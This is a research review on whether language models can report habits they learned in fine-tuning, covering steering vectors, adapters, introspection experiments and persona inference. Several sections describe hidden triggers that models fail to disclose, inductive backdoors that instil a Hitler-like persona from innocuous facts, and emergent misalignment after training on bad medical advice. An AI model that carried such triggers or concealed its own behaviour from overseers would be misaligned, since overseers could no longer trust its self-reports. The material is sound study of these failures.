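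They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each habit, with no general representation behind it. As further evidence, they report that the gambling and code vectors are almost unrelated. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Between the gambling and code vectors, it ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. After they removed whatever the gambling vectors shared with the code vectors, at least 92% of the answers about risk still matched the habit.

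This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model steered towards risk presumably does not start writing insecure code, so a model with excellent self-knowledge would not claim to write it. Vectors with the same effect also often have low similarity. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for a single arithmetic function several times with different random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low similarity.

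However, the failed transfer counts against one simple form of persona selection, in which both kinds of training select the same reckless character. If they had, the gambling vector should also have made the model admit to insecure code. For persona selection to explain the result, training would have to select a different character for each habit, perhaps a gambler and a sloppy programmer. Bozoukov and colleagues lean towards this reading, and suggest that the models may be adopting separate personas for separate contexts.

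### Preferences drawn at random

Gamblers and sloppy programmers are both familiar types, so both accounts can explain why a model trained to act like one also talks like one. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used preferences that no familiar type has. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a well-known name and one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Five attributes describe every option, and the researchers drew a weight ω<sub>i</sub> for each attribute at random between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher total

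*U* = ω<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + ω<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + ω<sub>5</sub>*x*<sub>5</sub>

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the option's value on attribute *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −60 and floor area a weight of 20, and ignore the other three attributes. A large condo with high ceilings (0.9 for height, 0.5 for area) scores −54 + 10 = −44. A smaller one with low ceilings (0.2 and 0.3) scores −12 + 6 = −6, so Macbeth takes the smaller one.

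The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without stating any of the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights the models were using with logistic regression, which measures how much each factor contributes to a yes-or-no decision. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

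In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to report only how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When the original models were asked the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo explains almost none of the result. The models also couldn't have inferred their preferences from their own earlier choices, because no conversation contained both a choice and a report.

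A correlation of about 0.5 leaves plenty of error, but the models had learned more than they first reported. Plunkett and colleagues trained them further on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The new examples contained no information about the tested characters, so they can only have made the models better at reporting what they had already learned. The same training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained preferences and had to come up with their own, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

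*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. All five learned to choose correctly, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of the models with four and eight billion weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

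Even the largest model learned to make the intended choices long before it could accurately report how it made them. Early in one training run, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only about 0.25. Three times as far into training, the figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no example in between had asked it to report anything.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that where a model stores its preferences affects how well it can report them. When they removed the adapter from one layer after another, the model that reported well lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the model that reported badly. They then took a 14-billion-weight model that had previously failed to report its preferences and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. Perhaps a model can state a preference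 only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce verbal answers to use it.

### The argument from arbitrary habits

The best support so far for the self-inference account comes from arbitrary habits. Pre-training text contains many gamblers, but surely no version of Macbeth who weights ceiling height and floor area in a ratio of −60 to 20, and few speakers who steer every conversation towards the word "ring". A model has to learn such traits from the fine-tuning examples because it has no ready-made character to select, and the experiments show that it can then state what it has learned.

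A defender of persona selection could reply that someone who wants to make another person say something is an ordinary character, and that training would only need to fill in the word. Similarly, Macbeth is a familiar character whose taste in condos pre-training didn't specify. Marks and colleagues allow for this kind of refinement. But the defender would then be conceding much of the self-inference account. A detail that the model infers from examples, attaches to a character and can later state is most of what that account means by a learned fact, at least if the character is the Assistant.

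In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the preferences belong to characters such as Jason Bourne or Macbeth, not to the Assistant. The instructions tell the model that its job is to make decisions on behalf of different people, and each question begins with a line such as "Imagine you are Jason Bourne". The characters have the same role as "City 50337" in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment. The result shows that a model can infer and report quite detailed numerical facts about a named character, but not that it would store such facts about itself. In the word game, the habit does belong to the Assistant, but one word is enough to express it.

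### Answers from a primed word

That simplicity leaves the word game open to another explanation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is accurate, but the model had not recognised anything about its own state before finishing it. Training on the word game could similarly keep the idea of a ring slightly active at all times, so that the model says "ring" whenever a question allows it.

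Fine-tuning does leave such traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly trained models with those of their originals on the first few words of random web pages. The differences often revealed the topic of the training, even though the pages were unrelated to it. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, they pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments". The test set also included models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, a task similar to Make Me Say. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. One could therefore test the priming explanation by training a model on the word game with such a mixture and checking whether it still gives the same self-reports.

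*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is open to the same objection. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to use randomly generated labels as the first or second word of its answers, and could afterwards predict its likely first word. But the researchers restricted the model's output to the 50 possible labels, so it only had to produce a label that training had made more likely.

Several of Bozoukov and colleagues' questions also would not distinguish priming from self-knowledge. A model that is only primed with "ring" can define a ring, pick the word from a list of ten or name a film with "ring" in the title. A better question is "The user said the word 'Ring.' How do you feel?" To answer "victorious", a model needs to represent the word as something it wanted the user to say. But the published rates pool all the questions, and a cheerful assistant might say "happy" whatever the word was.

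The *Interim Research Report* removed the word "you" from the gambling task's questions and found that the answers hardly changed. It takes this as evidence that the model has no separate mechanism for self-awareness. Priming predicts the same result, since a model primed towards boldness would favour the bold answer about anyone. But the test is not decisive, because asking whether risk is better than safety is very close to asking which one the model prefers.

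Lindsey recommends questions whose answers cannot come directly from the active concept. An example is whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" does not by itself produce "yes". Betley and colleagues' question about hidden triggers has this form, because neither a greeting nor a taste for gambling would prime a model to say that its behaviour depends on an incidental feature of the prompt. Priming is therefore least able to explain the results for this question, but they are also the weakest.

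Priming is a poor explanation of Plunkett and colleagues' result, though. Their models had to give 500 positive and negative numbers, a different set of five for each character. A general tendency to think about condos would not enable a model to report that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings.

### A report that may guide nothing else

A model's report of its own habit may not depend on that habit, even when the report is accurate and detailed. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training might change a model's behaviour and its self-description by separate routes. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had already raised the possibility that the self-report does not come from the habit and that the two are "two different effects of the same training data". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call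 Plunkett and colleagues' work the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but add that the models may be retrieving a stored description of their preferences rather than monitoring how they decide.

This is a serious objection to calling the reports introspection, but a much weaker one to the self-inference account, which says that a model acquires a stored description of itself. However, a model can store a description without acting on it, as Berglund and colleagues' smaller models did with the invented chatbots.

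Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause behind the models' choices and their reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with both adapters in a pair trained on the same new character. One was built on the version of the model that reported well, and the other on the version that reported badly. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and scored how closely the two patterns matched. A score of 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. The good reporters averaged 0.34 and the bad ones 0.08. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the score can't reliably classify a single model, but the difference in averages suggests that accurate reports and choices draw partly on the same stored information.

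If so, the information drives the choice and the report separately, and the report need not affect anything. The order of learning supports this. Atkinson and colleagues' model chose well when it could barely describe its preferences, so the ability to state them can't have produced the choices. A defender of self-inference could say that the model had already stored the fact in a form that it could not yet put into words. The early reports give this some support, because they were much better when the model could reason in writing before answering. But unless the fact has some further effect, saying that the model "knows" Macbeth's preferences adds little to saying that it chooses in line with them.

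Models also often fail to report their habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many models to have habits such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or always buying the cheapest home. They then asked open questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights described their habit less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. Adding an adapter trained on other models' correct self-descriptions raised the rates to between 38% and 77%. Unlike "Do you write secure or insecure code?", the researchers' questions did not hint at the topic. They had also mixed ordinary chat into some of the training sets, which should weaken any priming. Either difference could explain the low initial rates.

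Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that models also fail to mention habits that appear only under narrow conditions, such as replying in French after a rare code word, when asked general questions about themselves. They suggest that such questions prompt stock claims instilled by post-training, such as "I am helpful and harmless", and that the new habit is too weak to displace them. If so, the Assistant's description of itself comes mostly from its character from before fine-tuning, even while its behaviour follows the new data.

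The self-inference account needs evidence that a fact learned from examples changes more than the trained habit and the model's answers about it. The models that wrote insecure code may be such a case, since they also rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values and behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. However, that behaviour fits a familiar type of character, the villain, so it is weaker evidence than a similar effect from an arbitrary habit would be. The experiments did not test whether a model that can state its secret word, or Macbeth's preference in ceilings, infers anything further from that fact.

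## How one added vector can change both a choice and a self-description

A model trained only on gambles can start to choose differently and also call itself bold. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the gambling task and looked inside it to see whether one internal change caused both. They found that training did little more than add one vector to the model's activations, whatever text the model was reading, and that this vector changed both its choices and its self-description. Researchers disagree about whether the model still has to know anything about itself to give that description.

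### What the adapter adds

Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter. With the scaling factor that most researchers include, the output of an adapted layer is

*h* = (*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*)*x*

As before, *x* and *h* are the layer's input and output, *W* holds the original weights, and only *A* and *B* change in training. The constant α, chosen before training, scales the adapter's effect. Wang and colleagues used a rank *r* of 64 and an α of 32, so the product *BA* is multiplied by 32/64, or one half.

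The adapters were in the parts of the network that process each token separately, either in every layer or in just one. For the gambling task, a single adapter in any layer from about 20 to 30 worked as well as adapters in every layer, and layer 22 worked best. In a repeat of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks with unnamed cities and functions, adapters in every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, while a single adapter in the right layer produced some, probably because it was less able to overfit the training examples.

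With only one adapter, it is easy to calculate what it adds at each token *t*:

Δ*h*<sub>t</sub> = (α/*r*)*BAx*<sub>t</sub>

The adapter had 64 directions available but used essentially one on the two texts tested. The researchers computed Δ*h*<sub>t</sub> for the last 20 tokens of a training question and the last 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairwise cosine similarities among these 40 vectors had an absolute value close to 1. If the adapter had learned detailed rules about gambles, Δ*h*<sub>t</sub> should depend heavily on the text.

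The Trafalgar result alone doesn't show that the adapter adds a constant vector, because the absolute value of cosine similarity ignores both the sign and the size of a difference. The *Interim Research Report*, an earlier write-up from the same project, compared the differences without taking absolute values, on about 90 tokens of a Wikipedia passage about poetry. For a model trained to avoid risk, the similarity was close to 1 on every token but the first, so the sign was not flipping.

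### Replacing the adapter with a vector

A better test is to remove the adapter and add a fixed vector in its place. Wang and colleagues extracted one in two ways. They took the main direction of variation among 20 of the differences (their first principal component), or they scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged:

*v* = average of Δ*h*<sub>t</sub>/|Δ*h*<sub>t</sub>|

They set the vector's strength to match the adapter's average push along that direction. For one of the arithmetic functions, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and were worse overall. A constant push therefore captures much, but not always all, of what the adapter learned.

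They also trained vectors from scratch, starting from a random vector of length 1. Bozoukov and colleagues, who later repeated the exercise on insecure code and the word game, write the quantity to minimise as

*L*(*v*) = −log *P*(*Y* | *X*; *v*)

where *X* is a training question, *Y* is the desired answer and *P* is the probability that the model gives that answer with *v* added. For gambles, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the last token before the answer. For cities and functions, they added it only at the code name. On all three tasks, the trained vectors answered the out-of-context questions at least as well as the adapters did.

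Adding a trained vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can't have stored a new sentence about itself in them.

### Reading the vector through the vocabulary

To see what the vector might mean, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. For the model trained to play safe, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "lowering", "cautious", "reductions" and "cautions", along with words for reducing or lessening in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. They also included an apparently unrelated word, "clarinet", which came tenth with almost the same score as "cautious". The *Interim Research Report* lists "thrilling" and "exhilarating" among the lowest-scoring tokens.

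None of these tokens refers to the model. The readable part of the vector is about caution but doesn't indicate who is cautious. However, the method can only show single tokens, so it could not have revealed a statement like "I am cautious" even if the vector encoded one.

A vector that promotes "reduce" and "lower" may also distort some self-reports. Researchers often ask a model to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100, and such a vector might lower any rating of this kind, including one of a film's quality. Asking the model for ratings on unrelated scales would be a useful control.

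Only the gambling task gave readable vectors. The top tokens for Tokyo were fragments such as "teger" and "URI", with nothing about Japan. Even for gambles, the vectors trained from scratch were harder to read than the extracted ones. In the *Interim Research Report*, the top ten tokens for one vector trained from scratch included "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC".

### The hypothesis and where it falls short

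These results led Wang and colleagues to propose a "fuzzy hypothesis", that training pushes the activations towards a representation of caution that the model already uses in many tasks. This push makes every safe answer in the training data more likely, and it also makes "safety" more likely when someone later asks "Risk or safety?" This can happen without the model using its past choices or connecting them with the question.

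The vector could also represent a whole character rather than an abstract quality. Another team, led by Miles Wang, found a "toxic persona" feature in models trained on insecure code. It may be hard to tell whether a vector pushes a model towards caution or towards a cautious person.

The hypothesis implies that training finds *the* vector for a concept, but the evidence for this is less clear. If a code name stands for London, the obvious vector to add is the average activation on "London" minus the activation on the code name. Adding this vector works well in early layers, but training finds very different vectors. For functions, a learned vector was no more similar to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. On the gambling task, the trained and extracted vectors had a similarity of only about 0.5. Many different vectors evidently have much the same effect,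 so it is safer to say that adding one vector is enough than that the model has a single vector for risk.

The more serious failure was that Gemma's self-descriptions did not reveal hidden triggers. Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and avoid them otherwise, and it did so almost perfectly on new examples.

Surprisingly, a constant vector could also produce this conditional habit. The likely explanation involves attention, the step in which the network draws on earlier tokens. The network computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, then draws most on the tokens whose keys best match the query. A vector added at the last token can change its query to match the trigger's key. The network then draws on the trigger, which happens to push the model towards risk, but only when the trigger is present. In a preliminary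 check, restoring the original queries in every layer disabled the trigger.

This would also explain why the model can't report the habit. The vector makes the model sensitive to a particular phrase but doesn't push it towards the idea of having a trigger, so it gives the model no reason to answer "yes". A reader commenting on the *Interim Research Report* offered another explanation, that a model trained to play safe may deny having a trigger because hidden triggers sound unsafe. The researchers had already tried a version in which the model behaved normally without the trigger. The original model still claimed to have a trigger as often as the models that had one.

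### A push towards risk, or knowledge of one's own state

The deflationary reading is that the vector works like priming. It would push the model towards "risk", producing both the risky choice and the answer "risk", without the model storing any fact about itself. The *Interim Research Report* leans towards this reading. The researchers added the layer-22 vector at each layer in turn and found that it affected choices and self-descriptions in roughly the same layers. They concede in the comments that this isn't conclusive, partly because the questions about the model resemble the questions it trained on. One reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same result, that the model's representations of what it does and of how it would describe itself were already aligned before training.

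Lindsey reads the finding as a sign of introspection. Since adding a vector alone can produce the self-report, he suggests that models' awareness of their habits comes at least partly from a mechanism like those in his own experiments. Presumably he reasons that the model's weights contain no new sentence about itself, so the answer must come from its altered internal state.

In his main experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations. He added a vector for a word such as "bread" on some trials and asked the models whether they noticed anything. He recommends this kind of question because adding a vector for "bread" should not by itself make a model answer "yes". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the word about 20% of the time.

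A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post objected that a model might report an injected concept without detecting it. If the added vector pushes the model towards a word, the model might answer "yes" when asked whether it notices an injection, because that answer leads to using the word. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model that noticed nothing could still talk about any concept. Claude Opus 4.1 still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials, which makes the objection less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

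But even if Claude was introspecting in that experiment, it doesn't follow that Gemma was. Gemma's one-word answer about risk is more like naming "bread" than noticing that something has been injected. Lindsey requires that a self-report be accurate, depend on the state it describes, come from inside the model rather than from reading its own earlier output, and rest on a representation of the state *as* a state of the model. Gemma's answer can be accurate and not rely on earlier output. But it gives no evidence of such a representation, because the added vector could produce the word "risk" directly, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

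*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that noticing an injected vector and naming the word it represents rely on largely different parts of the network. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the researchers identified "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. An injected vector suppresses these gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal values, the model noticed injections 10.1% of the time instead of 39.5%. They also tested naming by making the model begin its answer by saying that it had noticed a word. There, the same change reduced how often it named the word only from 57.7% to 46.2%. They say the mechanism behind Wang and colleagues' result "may be related" to the one they studied.

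A direct test would be to add the risk vector and then return the gates to normal. If the self-report depends on the same mechanism as noticing, the model should stop calling itself bold but still choose risky gambles. If a push towards "risk" explains both the self-report and the choices, neither should change much.

Adding a risk vector to a base model would be another test. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported noticing an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, and its gate mechanism was much weaker. On the deflationary reading, a base model should still describe itself as bold when the vector is added, because it has the concept of risk. If the self-report depends on a mechanism that appears only in post-training, the base model should take more risks without reliably reporting that it does.

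The self-inference account predicts instead that the vector should change answers about "you" more than answers about Alice. If the vector simply pushes every answer towards risk, even answers about Nelson, there is no reason to expect this difference. But the trigger experiment shows that a constant vector can have conditional effects, so it would be worth training one on the data that Evans described, in which the Assistant gambles and Alice plays safe. If that vector made the model call itself bold and Alice cautious, it would be doing more than pushing every answer towards risk.

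### Vectors that move only one of the two

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, came closer to separating the readings. They built vectors from different sources, added them to the middle layers of four open models with seven or eight billion weights, and measured choices and self-reports separately. They measured choices with two games, in which the model decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of a loss, or how far to inflate a balloon that might burst. They measured self-reports with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks.

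The table shows the median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted only effects larger than about 3.5 as real.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
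| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

A vector built from the model's own choices had a huge effect on its later choices and hardly any on how it described itself. Vectors built from descriptions of people did the reverse. Only vectors built from instructions changed both, and much of their effect on choices came from cues such as "flip as many cards as possible". When Kocielnik and colleagues removed what these vectors shared with such cues, 32% of the effect on choices remained.

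The researchers also added a vector that made the model take more risks to one that made it describe itself as more cautious, or the reverse. In 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, its choices and its self-report moved in opposite directions.

This is evidence against the introspective reading, since a model that could detect its own inclination to gamble should have reported a push as large as 42 units. It is also evidence against the simplest deflationary reading. If choices and self-descriptions used one shared representation of risk, a vector for "adventurous person" should have changed the choices too.

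Yet Wang and colleagues trained their vector only on choices, and it still changed the self-report. This may be because their training questions covered many situations, so a vector had to represent something like risk in general to do well on them. Kocielnik and colleagues, by contrast, built each choice vector from a single game, and it kept only 7% of its effect in the other game. Such a vector may represent little more than "turn over more cards". If so, a model that turned over more cards but described itself as no more adventurous than before would arguably be describing itself accurately.

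A cleaner experiment would combine the two designs by training a vector on varied gambles, confirming that it changes the questionnaire answers, and then adding a second vector that cancels the first one's effect on choices. Morris and Plunkett point out that a model with a fixed belief that it is "risk-seeking" would keep saying so even if it stopped taking risks. If the self-report disappeared along with the risky choices, it would seem to depend on the inclination it describes. The second vector would have to act only on the choices, because if it pushed the model away from the idea of risk, the result would be the same under both readings.

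### One mechanism for true and false beliefs

Wang and colleagues explain how a push towards a concept can spread to new questions, but not why a model connects one trait with another. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies that step. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It will tend to conclude that Raul speaks French. If it learns that Alice codes in Java instead of that she speaks French, it will tend to conclude that Raul codes in Java. The same process produces both the sensible inference about French and the false one about Java.

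To test this, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on invented people. For a fifth of the people, the data gave both facts, and for the rest only the first. They then ranked ten possible answers from most to least probable according to the model, counting from 0, so random guessing would put the right answer at 4.5 on average. The right answer's average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairings of city and language, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for made-up pairings, such as a sport with a kind of music.

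Some of the scores on made-up pairings are weak. A model that had learned only what type of answer to give, and guessed among the five answers of that type, would average 2. Several results were close to that, and Qwen-2-7B did no better than chance, scoring 4.55 when the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages. Models clearly learned other made-up pairings, sometimes from as few as four examples per pairing.

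Huang and colleagues also proved why training forms these connections in a very small network with one attention layer. The network has a matrix *M* that links people to answers. The researchers compared training *M* directly with training two matrices whose product is *M*, as real models do. Both versions can represent the same solutions, but training leads them to different ones.

Training *M* directly favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Nothing in the data requires a link between Raul and French, so that entry gets no advantage over the other languages. Training two factors instead favours a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and tends to be low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. Reusing Alice's pattern for Raul is then cheaper than building a new one, and Alice's pattern includes French. If *m*<sub>train</sub>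 people in each group have both facts in the data and *m*<sub>test</sub> have only the first, the right answer for someone like Raul beats every wrong one by a margin of at least

min{√(*m*<sub>train</sub>/*m*<sub>test</sub>), 1}

on a scale where the training examples have a margin of at least 1. When a fifth of the people have both facts, the ratio is 1/4 and the guaranteed margin is 1/2. With *M* trained directly, the right answer has no advantage over the other languages. Nothing in the proof depends on whether living in Paris *causes* anyone to speak French.

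An adapter is also a product of two trained matrices, *B* and *A*, so the same tendency toward few patterns may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapter used only one direction. However, Huang and colleagues did not study adapters, and their proof doesn't cover a network as large as Gemma.

If models learn about themselves in this way, the Assistant is in Raul's position. Pre-training data describes many people who take risks and also have other traits, while fine-tuning data shows only that the Assistant takes risks. The model may then attribute those other traits to the Assistant, whether or not they fit. If gamblers in novels usually drink, a model trained on gambles might say it likes whisky, and it would have inferred this in the same way it correctly inferred that it takes risks. A correct self-report about a trained habit is therefore little reason to trust what the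 model says about its other traits.

Persona selection also predicts the fondness for whisky, because hard-drinking gamblers are familiar characters. Made-up pairings like those of Huang and colleagues could help tell the accounts apart. Researchers could train a model on invented people, with risk-takers who collect stamps and cautious people who keep bees, and train the Assistant only to gamble. If the Assistant then said it collected stamps, no character from pre-training would explain the answer. The model would have inferred something false about itself from a connection it had learned only in fine-tuning.

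## Old bird names and biographical clues: models that take on an identity nobody stated

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* that a model could take on a whole identity that its training examples never mentioned. This goes further than inferring a single trait, as when a model learns to gamble and then calls itself bold. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer the request "Name a bird species" with names that people used in the 19th century but don't use today. Afterwards, the model answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

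### From birds to a century, and from Wagner to Hitler

The model was trained for three epochs on only 208 examples. The resulting identity was rather loose. The US had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, when the telegraph was about 40 years old and the telephone was newer. In the 1840s, when the telegraph really was new, the country had at most 30 states. Betley and colleagues therefore use "19th-century persona" for a collection of behaviours and characters that may share nothing except the assumption that it is the 19th century.

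In a second experiment, they trained a model to use the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. Wrocław, for instance, was Breslau until 1945. The model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Many Germans still say "Breslau" today, so a present-day German would also have roughly fitted the examples.

They also trained a model to name only Israeli foods when a user asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. They then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into "features", which often correspond to recognisable topics. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training a model on narrow choices about gambles pushed it towards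 a general concept.

One model was trained on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each was harmless and true of many other people, such as a liking for Wagner's music. After training, the model behaved like Hitler and gave harmful answers on a wide range of subjects. The facts identify him in combination, as the distances identify the city in Treutlein and colleagues' task. If each fact were true of one person in ten, independently of the others, ten facts would be enough to pick out one person in ten billion. Unlike in the city task, the hidden identity was the Assistant's own, because the examples presented the tastes and biographical details as belonging to the Assistant. Training may not be necessary to produce this effect. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Berczi and colleagues brought out such personas just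 by putting the facts in the prompt.

Betley and colleagues reproduced some of the experiments on open models, so the effect is not unique to GPT-4.1. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) have since produced 19th-century personas in bulk. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, they searched automatically for small datasets of about 150 questions and answers that look like ordinary training data but cause an unexpected behaviour. One of their eight target behaviours was answering as if in the 19th century, which they tested with questions such as "what year is it?"

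The researchers found all the datasets by training a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. Of the datasets that gave this model a 19th-century persona, 85% also made 19th-century answers more common in all five other Qwen and Llama models they tested. Across all eight behaviours, the figure was 72%. But the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same datasets again.

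### Three speakers who fit the examples

Why should a model that learns old names for birds forget twelve states? Betley and colleagues offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*:

*P*(*H* | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *H*) · *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*)

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and *P*(*D* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. They consider three hypotheses about the Assistant, that it is a modern assistant (*H*<sub>modern</sub>), a 19th-century speaker (*H*<sub>old</sub>), or a speaker who is old-fashioned about birds and modern about everything else (*H*<sub>birds</sub>).

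A modern assistant would almost never give 208 outdated names in a row, so *P*(*D* | *H*<sub>old</sub>) is far higher than *P*(*D* | *H*<sub>modern</sub>). That is enough to defeat the modern assistant, but not to choose between the other two. Every prompt in the training set asks for a bird, and on that question the two old-fashioned speakers behave identically by definition:

*P*(*D* | *H*<sub>old</sub>) = *P*(*D* | *H*<sub>birds</sub>)

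If we divide Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other, both the likelihoods and *P*(*D*) cancel:

*P*(*H*<sub>old</sub> | *D*) / *P*(*H*<sub>birds</sub> | *D*) = *P*(*H*<sub>old</sub>) / *P*(*H*<sub>birds</sub>)

However many birds the model sees, the ratio stays where it began.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before training the modern assistant is 10,000 times as probable as the 19th-century speaker, who is 100 times as probable as the speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds. Suppose also that the modern assistant gives an outdated name 1% of the time and the other two give one 50% of the time. Each example with an outdated name then multiplies the odds of either old-fashioned speaker relative to the modern assistant by 50.

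| Speaker (all numbers invented) | Before training | After 2 examples | After 4 examples | After 208 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant | 99.99% | 79.8% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| 19th-century speaker | 0.01% | 20.0% | 98.9% | 99% |
| Old-fashioned only about birds | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1% |

If the priors of the last two speakers were swapped, fine-tuning on the same 208 examples would produce a model that uses old bird names and knows that there are 50 states.

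The explanation depends on why the broad hypothesis should have the higher prior. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's pre-training data contained many texts by 19th-century speakers and none by people who sound Victorian only when discussing birds. The model should therefore use more of its capacity to represent 19th-century speakers. A short round of training with a LoRA adapter probably can't add much to the model's existing representations.

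This explanation is persona selection stated in probabilities. Its weakness, as Betley and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is post hoc. If the model had become old-fashioned only about birds, one could have said that the prior favoured that outcome instead. The explanation needs a way to measure the prior independently of how the model turned out.

### What a narrow habit costs

In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task becomes harmful in general. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general questions.

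Getting a model to be harmful only about medicine was surprisingly difficult. They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects:

loss = −log *P*(bad medical answers) + λ · KL(answers on other subjects)

Training minimizes the loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general questions. The network can evidently represent a habit limited to medical advice, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

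They then compared the narrow and general solutions, using a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter in turn. When they scaled each solution up and down, the narrow one typically needed larger weights to reach its best loss on the medical examples, and even its best was worse than the general one's. They also added noise to each set of trained weights *x*:

*x*′ = √(1 − ε²) · *x* + ε*y*

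Here *y* is random and at right angles to *x*, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution deteriorated faster than the general one. When the penalty was removed from a narrow model, further training made it drift back to the general solution.

The size of the weights connects this to the prior. If we assume that the probability of a weight change θ follows a bell curve centred on no change, then

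log *P*(θ) = −‖θ‖²/2σ² + constant

where ‖θ‖ is the size of the change and σ the width of the curve. A habit that needs a larger change then has a lower prior. Betley and colleagues cite the result for this reason and suggest running the same tests on their own models.

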